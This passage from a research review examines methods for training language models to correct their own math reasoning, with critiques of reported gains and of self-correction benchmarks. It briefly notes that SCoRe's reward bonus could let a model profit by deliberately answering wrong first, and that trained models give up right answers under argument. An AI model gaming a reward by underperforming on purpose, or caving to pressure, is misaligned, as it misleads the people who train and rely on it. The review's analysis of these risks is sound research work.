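If the 360 answers were independent, the 1.7B student's score would typically vary by about 2.6 points by chance, and the difference between two such scores by about 3.7. The 95% range for the 3.89-point gain would then run from about −3 to +11. That range is too wide for these particular 90 problems, because a problem that a model always or never solves adds no chance variation. If such problems halve the variance, the range is about −1 to +9. Both ranges include zero, so the gain for this one student could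 be due to chance.

The results are more convincing when the three sizes are combined. RC-OPD gets 40 more answers right than OPSD out of 1,080, an average gain of 3.7 points. The range is about 0 to 8 points if all answers are independent and 1 to 7 if the variance is half as large. These ranges don't account for variation from training runs or the choice of problems. RC-OPD is probably better than OPSD on these contests, but the size of its advantage is very uncertain.

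Shen and colleagues describe the RC-OPD scores as averages over three training runs, which would narrow the ranges, but the scores look like those of single runs. All nine contest scores are multiples of 1/120, as a single run with 30 problems and four attempts at each would give. Averages over three runs would be multiples of 1/360, and all nine would also be multiples of 1/120 only about once in 20,000 cases.

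The 1.7B score of 44.17% may also be partly luck, if the team chose its final settings by picking the version with the best contest score. Seven other versions, with different prefix weights, different numbers of repairs or one component missing, scored between 40.56% and 42.78%. All beat OPSD's 40.28%, but by at most 2.5 points.

A separate test gives clearer evidence. Shen and colleagues took 100 problems that the untrained Qwen3-4B had got wrong, kept each attempt up to its first error, and had three models continue from the same valid prefix. Each model wrote four endings per problem:

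| Model | Right answers out of 400 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen3-4B | 121 | 30.25% |
| OPSD | 186 | 46.50% |
| RC-OPD | 219 | 54.75% |

The 8.25-point lead over OPSD is more than twice what chance would typically produce if the 400 answers were independent. The untrained model's score is less informative because the team chose problems on which that model had failed. The test also cut off endings at 8,192 tokens, which would favor a model that writes less. The prefixes contain no errors, so the test measures how well a student avoids mistakes but not whether it can notice them.

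RC-OPD may work mostly by preserving sound reasoning. Shen and colleagues measured how far training had moved the 1.7B student's probabilities on valid prefixes. The KL divergence from the untrained model was 0.138 after RC-OPD, 45% lower than the 0.250 after OPSD. At the faulty steps, they measured the distance from a copy that was given the diagnosis. RC-OPD reduced that distance by only 4%, from 0.228 to 0.218.

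### Gains without the right solution

Qwen3's *thinking mode*, in which the models write long reasoning and question their own steps before answering, complicates all the OPSD and RC-OPD results. In both methods, the student writes its training attempts with the mode off, while the teacher copy runs with it on. Training can therefore pass on the habit of thinking at length along with any mathematical guidance.

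In *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?*, Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026) separated the two by changing what the copy saw. These are Qwen3-8B's average scores on the same three contests, with its thinking mode on or off during the test. Each score after training is the best checkpoint's average over four training runs.

| Teacher copy | Thinking on at test | Thinking off at test |
|---|---|---|
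| None (untrained student) | 63.1% | 19.3% |
| Thinking, with the reference solution | 65.0% | 33.1% |
| Thinking, with no solution | 65.3% | 44.6% |
| Thinking, with another problem's solution | 65.1% | 33.2% |
| Not thinking, with the reference solution | 64.6% | 19.5% |

The correct solution made no useful difference. When the student could think at test time, every version gained about two points. When it couldn't, the large gains came from copies that were thinking, and the copy with no solution did best. Across all the Qwen3 sizes and another model family, the correct solution gave the best average in only 3 of 18 comparisons, each time by less than a point.

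Li and colleagues independently reached a similar conclusion. With the thinking modes mismatched, as in OPSD, three Qwen3 students averaged 56.2% with a solution and 55.4% without one, up from 53.5% before training. When thinking was on for both student and copy, OPSD lowered the average to 50.7%.

One test gave the copy only a final answer. Qwen3-1.7B rose from 34.0% to 39.9% when the answers were right and to 42.2% when they were consistently wrong, while OLMo-3-7B-Think got worse either way. The content of a solution mattered a little in one setting. With short attempts and matched modes, on average, five models gained 0.9 points from the right solution and lost 0.7 from an unrelated one.

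These findings weaken the case for OPSD more than the case for RC-OPD. RC-OPD has the same mismatch of modes, which probably explains some of its gain over the untrained student but can't explain its lead over OPSD. That lead could still come from training on different parts of the attempt, regardless of what the hints contain. A good control would keep the error locations but give the copy hints from other problems. If the scores stayed the same, the teacher's explanations would not be contributing to them.

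ROSD's comparison with and without the reflection is the best evidence that the content matters, but the training may not transfer well. When Adhinarta and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with SDPO on one science at a time, its average score on the other subjects fell by 7 to 17 points, while GRPO raised it by about one. SDPO's earlier programming gains were measured on the training problems, with extra checks. On new problems, SDPO lowered three models' scores by 0.5 to 9.9 points, while GRPO raised them by 2.6 to 4.9. Zhao, Ma and colleagues report that ROSD transfers between subjects better than SDPO does, but this is weak evidence that ROSD transfers well, because SDPO transfers so poorly.

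### ZPPO: teacher text in the prompt only

Lee and colleagues' own method, Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization (ZPPO), avoids making the student match a teacher's probabilities at all. It adds teacher text to the prompt, has the student write its own answer, and trains on that answer with reinforcement learning. On problems where fewer than half of the student's attempts succeed, it adds two kinds of prompt:

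- **A right and a wrong candidate.** The prompt contains a correct teacher solution and one of the student's wrong attempts, in random order. It states that one is correct and the other wrong, but not which. The teacher shortens both first, which also makes it harder to tell them apart by style.
- **Only wrong candidates.** The prompt lists the wrong answers from the student's attempts, with shortened versions of the reasoning, and states that they are all wrong.

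The student also continues to practice on the plain problem. Hard problems go into a store and come back until the student succeeds in at least half of its attempts without candidates, or until newer problems replace them.

For the marble problem, the first prompt might show one solution with the answer 260 and another with the answer 180. The prompt doesn't point out the missing jar, so the student has to work out which solution is correct. In a correction trace, the teacher has already identified the error.

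Lee and colleagues tried several versions of the prompt with a 2B student. GPT-6 Astra judged how often the student copied a candidate when answering these prompts. The test scores are for ordinary problems without candidates.

| Candidates in the training prompt | Answers copied | Text tests | Image tests | Video tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (GRPO with the store of hard problems) | – | 47.4 | 59.2 | 61.9 |
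| Right and wrong, anonymous | 14% | 49.1 | 60.8 | 62.6 |
| Right and wrong, not anonymous | 79% | 46.5 | 57.9 | 60.3 |
| Right only | 87% | 46.3 | 57.6 | 60.2 |
| Final answers only | 0% | 47.1 | 58.9 | 62.0 |
| Candidates from unrelated problems | 3% | 46.9 | 58.4 | 61.4 |

When shown only the correct candidate, the student solved 88% of the training prompts from the start, so it had little left to learn except copying. It ended up worse on all three kinds of test than a student that had seen no candidates. When shown the anonymous pair, it solved 23% at first and 56% by the end, and improved on all three. The low scores for unrelated candidates show that the candidates' content matters here, unlike in the OPSD experiments.

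The full method, with both kinds of prompt, reached 50.4 on text, 62.0 on images and 63.2 on video. Extra compute doesn't seem to explain the gain. ZPPO trained for 79 hours and GRPO for 69. Doubling the number of GRPO attempts increased its training time to 123 hours but raised its averages by at most half a point.

ZPPO also helps with problems that the student initially fails on every attempt. Of those that reappeared in training at least once, the 2B student learned to solve 28% at least half the time, compared with 4% under GRPO. For problems it initially solved in one of eight attempts, the shares were 54% and 14%. These are training problems, so the figures measure learning but don't measure transfer to new problems.

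Lee and colleagues also describe SocraticPO, in which a teacher gives guidance partway through a student's wrong attempt. The student then continues that attempt, and earns a smaller reward for success than it would have earned alone. This is closer to a correction trace than ZPPO is, because the student has to recover from its own faulty text. In ZPPO, the student starts each answer afresh, and when the teacher can't solve the problem either, the student gets only a list of wrong answers.

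## Testing whether the student can now correct itself

Most of the gains so far are in a student's first answer to a problem. Self-correction needs a separate test, in which the student answers, reviews its own work without help, and answers again.

### Counting what a review changes

The test works like this:

1. The student solves a set of new problems, and the researcher records which answers are right.
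2. The student sees its own solution again, with a request to review it that doesn't reveal whether the answer is right.
3. The student gives a final answer, which may be the same one.
4. The researcher counts the answers that changed from wrong to right and from right to wrong.

Suppose a student gets 70 of 100 problems right at first. Its review fixes 9 wrong answers and breaks 4 right ones, for a net gain of 5:

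| | Right after review | Wrong after review | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right at first | 66 | 4 | 70 |
| Wrong at first | 9 | 21 | 30 |
| Total | 75 | 25 | 100 |

The net gain depends on the first score as well as on how well the student reviews:

net gain = (1 − a) × f − a × b

Here a is the share of first answers that are right, f is the share of wrong answers that the review fixes, and b is the share of right answers that it breaks. In the example, f is 9/30 = 30% and b is 4/70 = 5.7%. If training raised the first score to 90 and left both rates unchanged, the review would fix 3 answers and break about 5, lowering the score even though the student reviews as well as before. Researchers should therefore report both rates, not just the net gain.

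When five models reviewed their own answers to *MatSciBench* (2025), a set of materials science questions, they corrected 233 wrong answers but made 342 correct ones wrong, which lowered accuracy by 2.1 points. Accuracy fell by 2.6 points on easy questions and 1.1 on hard ones, as expected from the formula. About 70% of the newly wrong answers arose mainly because the model wrongly found fault with a correct solution.

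A hundred problems are too few for this test. If each of the 13 changes in the example were equally likely to help or hurt, a split at least as uneven as 9 to 4 would occur about a quarter of the time.

### How hints inflate the result

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, showed that some early successes depended on the answer key. The methods they examined checked each answer against the key and stopped the review as soon as it was right, so the model could never break a right answer. The student in the example would score 79 this way instead of 75. Huang and colleagues ran up to two rounds of review with and without the key:

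| Model and test | First answer | Review with the key | Review without the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CSQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CSQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

GPT-3.5's gain on CSQA with the answer key may not involve reasoning. The questions have five options, so a model told that its answer is wrong can guess among the other four. Two different guesses per question would fix half of the wrong answers and raise the score to 87.9%, close to the 89.7% in the table.

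If the researcher sends back only the wrong answers, telling the student that it made a mistake inflates the result in the same way. LeMa's instruction says that the solution is incorrect, so a student trained on it needs a different instruction for the review test.

Even a neutral request to review an answer can make a student less accurate. Huang and colleagues asked Llama-2 to assume that its answer "could be either correct or incorrect" and report any serious problems. After one round of this review, its GSM8K score fell from 62.0% to 43.5%. When they instead asked it to verify whether the answer was correct and explain why, the score fell only to 58.0%. It is therefore worth trying several wordings before concluding that a student can't correct itself.

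For a fair test, the first prompt also has to state the task's requirements clearly. In one writing task, a model had to use every word on a list, but the original prompt didn't make this clear. Reviewing raised the share of words used from 44% to 67%. When Huang and colleagues stated the requirement at the start, the first attempt reached 81.8% and the review lowered it to 75.1%.

A review also takes more computation than a single answer, so the comparison should include other methods that use the same amount. Huang and colleagues had three copies of a model debate their answers, producing nine responses per problem, and got 83.0% on GSM8K. A majority vote over nine independent answers got 88.2%.

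In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) compared having a model review its answer with having it answer again. On multiple-choice mathematics questions, reviewing was no better than answering again for four of five models, and slightly worse for the fifth. People who reviewed their own answers to the same questions improved from 83% to 88% on average. Tao and colleagues argue that a model can't reduce its uncertainty by rereading its own answer, because the answer contains no outside information. But the people had no outside information either, so the lack of it can't fully explain the difference between people and models.

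### SuperCorrect's second pass

Yang and colleagues asked their trained Qwen student to check each step of its solutions and correct any errors. This second pass raised the student's accuracy by 5 to 6 points, while other models gained little or got worse. Yang and colleagues don't report how many wrong answers the second pass corrected and how many right answers it made wrong.

They also don't report the same test for a student that had only the template fine-tuning. The closest comparison is Reflexion, which raised that student's MATH score by only 0.7 points. This suggests that the preference training improved the student's reviewing, although the two kinds of review used different prompts.

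Yang and colleagues also gave their students 500 flawed solutions and measured how often they found the faulty step and how often they corrected it:

| Student | Found the error, before → after preference training | Corrected it, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 43% → 67% | 12% → 46% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31% → 49% | 8% → 27% |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 23% → 42% | 7% → 23% |

The improvements are large, but the grading was circular because o1-preview judged the students against o1-mini's corrections. The 500 solutions also came from Yang and colleagues' own dataset. If they overlap with the 10,000 training pairs, the students may have already seen corrections of the same errors.

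These rates don't translate directly into accuracy. The Qwen student gets 70.2% of MATH problems right at first. If it fixed 46% of the remaining 29.8%, its score would rise by almost 14 points, not 5 or 6. There are several possible reasons for the gap:

- **Right answers are missing from the test.** All 500 solutions contain an error, so a student that finds fault with everything loses nothing. In a real review, it would break right answers. Breaking 12% of them would be enough to reduce a 14-point gain to about 5.5.
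- **A corrected step is not a finished solution.** Shen and colleagues' small student reached the right answer only about half the time after one repair.
- **The remaining errors may be harder.** The 500 solutions came from students that had not yet had preference training. Training probably removed the easier errors first. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports a similar pattern across models: the weaker ones corrected 1.6 to 1.7 times as large a share of their own errors as a stronger one did, perhaps because their errors were shallower.

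### The same error in someone else's words

A student that fails to fix an error may lack the necessary knowledge or may have it and not use it. *Self-Correction Bench* separates these cases by putting the same error in two places. In one version, the user's message contains both the question and a wrong answer, such as 1 + 1 = 3. In the other, the wrong answer is at the start of the model's own reply, and the model continues from there. If the model gives the right answer only in the first version, it had the necessary knowledge.

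The benchmark measures the gap as follows:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply / accuracy with the error in the user's message)

Across 14 models without built-in extended reasoning, the average blind spot was 64.5%. This is a relative gap, not the share of all errors that the models miss. With a gap of that size, a model that recovers from 60% of the errors in the user's message would recover from about 21% of the same errors in its own reply.

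The errors in the main test were planted or taken from other models' solutions, so they are not really the model's own. When the test instead used errors that models had made naturally and left uncorrected, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them in a user's message. They may have lacked the knowledge to find the rest. The blind spot is real, but it probably explains a fairly small share of ordinary failures.

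Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% without any training. "But" and "However" helped less. With thinking mode off, Qwen3-14B recovered from 11.7% of the errors in its own replies. Adding "Wait" raised this to 86.8%, slightly above the 84.3% it reached with thinking mode on. Ordinary fine-tuning data contains hardly any such words, so the model may rarely have been trained on answers that change direction partway through.

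The benchmark result doesn't show that adding "Wait" to every answer would help, because every item contains an error, so always revising the answer can't lower a model's score. The word also works less well on natural errors. *Learning Self-Correction in Vision-Language Models via Rollout Augmentation* (2026) reports that after standard reinforcement learning, adding similar words turned wrong answers into right ones in at most 0.3% of samples.

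The blind spot affects how correction traces should be formatted. In LeMa, the wrong solution is part of the input, like someone else's work, so a student could learn to correct an error there and still miss the same error in its own reply. LEMMA and SFS-DPO have the student continue from a wrong step as if it had just written it, which is closer to what it has to do when solving a problem. The 5,306 examples that reduced the blind spot by 76% also placed the reconsidering inside the model's own reply. The benchmark doesn't compare the two formats directly, but putting the faulty steps in the student's turn takes no extra work and seems safer.

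### Why stored corrections transferred poorly

Kumar and colleagues tested whether a model can learn self-correction from stored revisions. Gemini 1.5 Flash produced the data itself, without a teacher. In one version, they fine-tuned it on its successful revisions, in three rounds. In another, they paired its wrong solutions with right ones to the same problems. They then compared both with SCoRe, their reinforcement learning method, on 500 MATH problems:

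| Training | First answer | After review | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Successful revisions | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| Wrong and right pairs | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

Fine-tuning on successful revisions made the review more harmful, probably because every example ends in a change. After fine-tuning on pairs, the review fixed 27 wrong answers and made 18 correct ones wrong. That net gain of nine problems, or 1.8 points, could easily be chance.

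Kumar and colleagues blame two problems. One is *behavior collapse*, in which the model learns to give a good first answer and then barely change it. The other is *distribution shift*, in which stored corrections go out of date as the model changes. As fine-tuning on pairs continued, the model got better at correcting first answers written by the original model but worse at correcting its own new ones.

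A programming test shows the same split. Fine-tuning on pairs raised the model's success at repairing another model's faulty programs from 47.3% to 59.8%. But when it reviewed its own programs for a different set of tasks, its score fell from 56.1% to 54.3%. Testing only the repair of stored errors would have made the training look successful.

SCoRe has the model write both answers during training, so the corrections always concern its current mistakes. This alone didn't prevent collapse: with ordinary reinforcement learning, the model soon learned to keep its first answer. Kumar and colleagues therefore train in two stages:

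1. The model earns a reward for a right second answer, while a penalty keeps its first answers close to those of the original model. It can't succeed just by improving the first answer.
2. The model earns a reward for both answers, plus a bonus of α × (second reward − first reward), where α is a positive number.

With α = 2, for example, the second answer earns 3 if it changes from wrong to right, 1 if it stays right, 0 if it stays wrong, and −2 if it changes from right to wrong. Over both answers, a wrong answer followed by a right one earns 3, while two right answers earn 2, so the model could in principle gain by deliberately getting its first answer wrong. It doesn't seem to have done so, because its first-answer accuracy was 60.0% both with and without the bonus. Removing the bonus reduced the gain from reviewing from 4.4 points to 2.6.

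Kumar and colleagues report that SCoRe improved self-correction by 15.6 points. Before training, self-correction lowered the model's accuracy by 11.2 points, and afterwards it raised it by 4.4. Nearly all of the improvement came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones, which fell from 15.8% of problems to 1.4%. The share of problems where the model fixed a wrong answer rose only from 4.6% to 5.8%. The trained model had fewer wrong answers to fix, but the share of those it fixed also rose only from about 10% to 14.5%.

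Stored traces from a teacher might do better, because a teacher can add knowledge the student lacks and explain the cause of an error. Reinforcement learning has limits too. *Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found that it did not bring out self-correction in Korean in models that reasoned poorly in the language.

### Corrections during a solution

The August 2026 paper on SFS-DPO, *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs*, measures corrections that the student makes while it is still solving the problem. There is no separate review. A program looks for phrases such as "Wait, something seems off" to identify the corrections. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, including S²R, a method that combines fine-tuning with reinforcement learning:

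| Training | MATH accuracy | Self-correction rate | Wrong steps flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEMMA | 48.5% | 45.3% | 49.9% |
| S²R | 48.7% | 46.5% | 54.6% |
| SFS-DPO | 51.0% | 28.8% | 33.2% |
| SFS-DPO-R | 51.7% | 23.9% | 35.9% |

The researchers conclude that their students correct themselves less often but more selectively. This is plausible, but they use the self-correction rate inconsistently. They define it as how often a solution with a correction reaches the right answer, but discuss it as how often solutions contain a correction. Under their definition, LEMMA's corrections succeeded almost twice as often as SFS-DPO-R's, which is hard to reconcile with their conclusion. If the rate instead measures how often students correct themselves, it doesn't show whether the corrections worked.

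The same uncertainty affects the comparison before and after training. With SFS-DPO-R, the rate rose for five of the seven students, including Qwen2.5-Math-7B, where it went from 21.0% to 42.1%. It fell for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, although both became more accurate. The share of wrong steps flagged is easier to interpret, but a student that flagged every step would score 100%, and there is no matching figure for correct steps flagged by mistake.

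Some of the printed examples show real corrections. In one, a concertgoer says 48 people attended, which overstates the audience by 20%. The SFS-DPO-R student first subtracts 20% of 48 and gets 38.4 people. It then rejects this as impossible, applies the 20% to the true number instead, and calculates 48 / 1.2 = 40. The untrained model rounds 38.4 to 38. The fractional number of people reveals the error here, but many errors leave no such clue.

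Another example is less convincing. The student has to find the maximum of a² + b² + c² + d² for nonnegative numbers that add up to 1. It first gets ¼, then declares the previous step incorrect and gives an upper bound of 1 as the answer. The answer is right, but the student never shows that the bound can be reached, as it is when a = 1 and the others are 0.

One way to test whether SFS-DPO teaches self-correction would be to stop each solution just before a correction and have the student finish it with and without the correcting phrase. Counting how many answers change from wrong to right and from right to wrong would help separate useful corrections from those that make no difference.

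### Whether reasoning models still need taught correction

Reasoning models write long solutions before they answer, and reinforcement learning already rewards them for recovering from mistakes. On *Self-Correction Bench*, these models had little or no blind spot. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), Qwen3-4B explicitly recovered from 42.7% of the errors inserted into GSM8K solutions and 81.9% of those inserted into MATH solutions.

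Models from the DeepSeek-R1 family openly corrected fewer than 6% of the GSM8K errors, but still gave the right final answer in 55% to 78% of cases while the error remained in their reasoning. They may have corrected the error without writing the correction down, or solved the problem again in the final answer. Counting phrases such as "Wait" would miss these recoveries.

Reviewing after an answer is much less productive. Kang and colleagues examined eight reasoning models and found that over 90% of the checks made after a model reached an answer simply confirmed that answer. Usually fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one, and the models checked more on easy problems than on hard ones. According to *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025), DeepSeek-R1's checks after answering fixed only five failed answers, all by correcting the format. In Tao and colleagues' test,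 a separate review raised DeepSeek-R1's score from 94.8% to 95.3% on the mathematics questions but lowered it from 53.6% to 52.0% on questions about time.

One explanation is that a reasoning model has already corrected what it can by the time it answers. It may also be poor at judging its own work. In *RiddleBench* (2025), the reasoning model QwQ 32B recognized flawed reasoning 44.1% of the time when another model had written it, but only 17.3% of the time when QwQ had written it. The two sets of flawed reasoning were different, so part of the gap may exist because QwQ's own errors were harder for it to detect.

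*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) reports gains over ordinary prompting when models review their own answers, especially on tasks where the model can easily check its answer, though some stronger models gained little. For example, a student can check its solution to an equation by substituting it back in, but it has no such check for whether it misread a word problem.

More reinforcement learning on right answers doesn't seem to stop a model from abandoning a right answer when challenged. Abbasloo and Cheng (2026), in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, trained Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2 9B in several ways, including with SCoRe, then had other models argue against their answers. The trained models gave better first answers but abandoned right ones about as often as before. This test is harsher than a neutral review because the student faces a specific argument for a wrong answer.

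Abbasloo and Cheng then trained the models on that decision. The model answers a problem, argues against its own answer in a separate context, judges whether the objection is valid, and answers again. It earns a reward for answering correctly and for judging the objection correctly, and it loses the same amount for giving up a right answer as for rejecting a valid objection. Compared with the other training methods, this lowered the share of right answers the models gave up by an average of 25 points for Qwen and 36 for Gemma. The training needed an answer key but no teacher. Teacher correction traces usually start from solutions already known to be wrong, so they give a student no practice in defending a right one.
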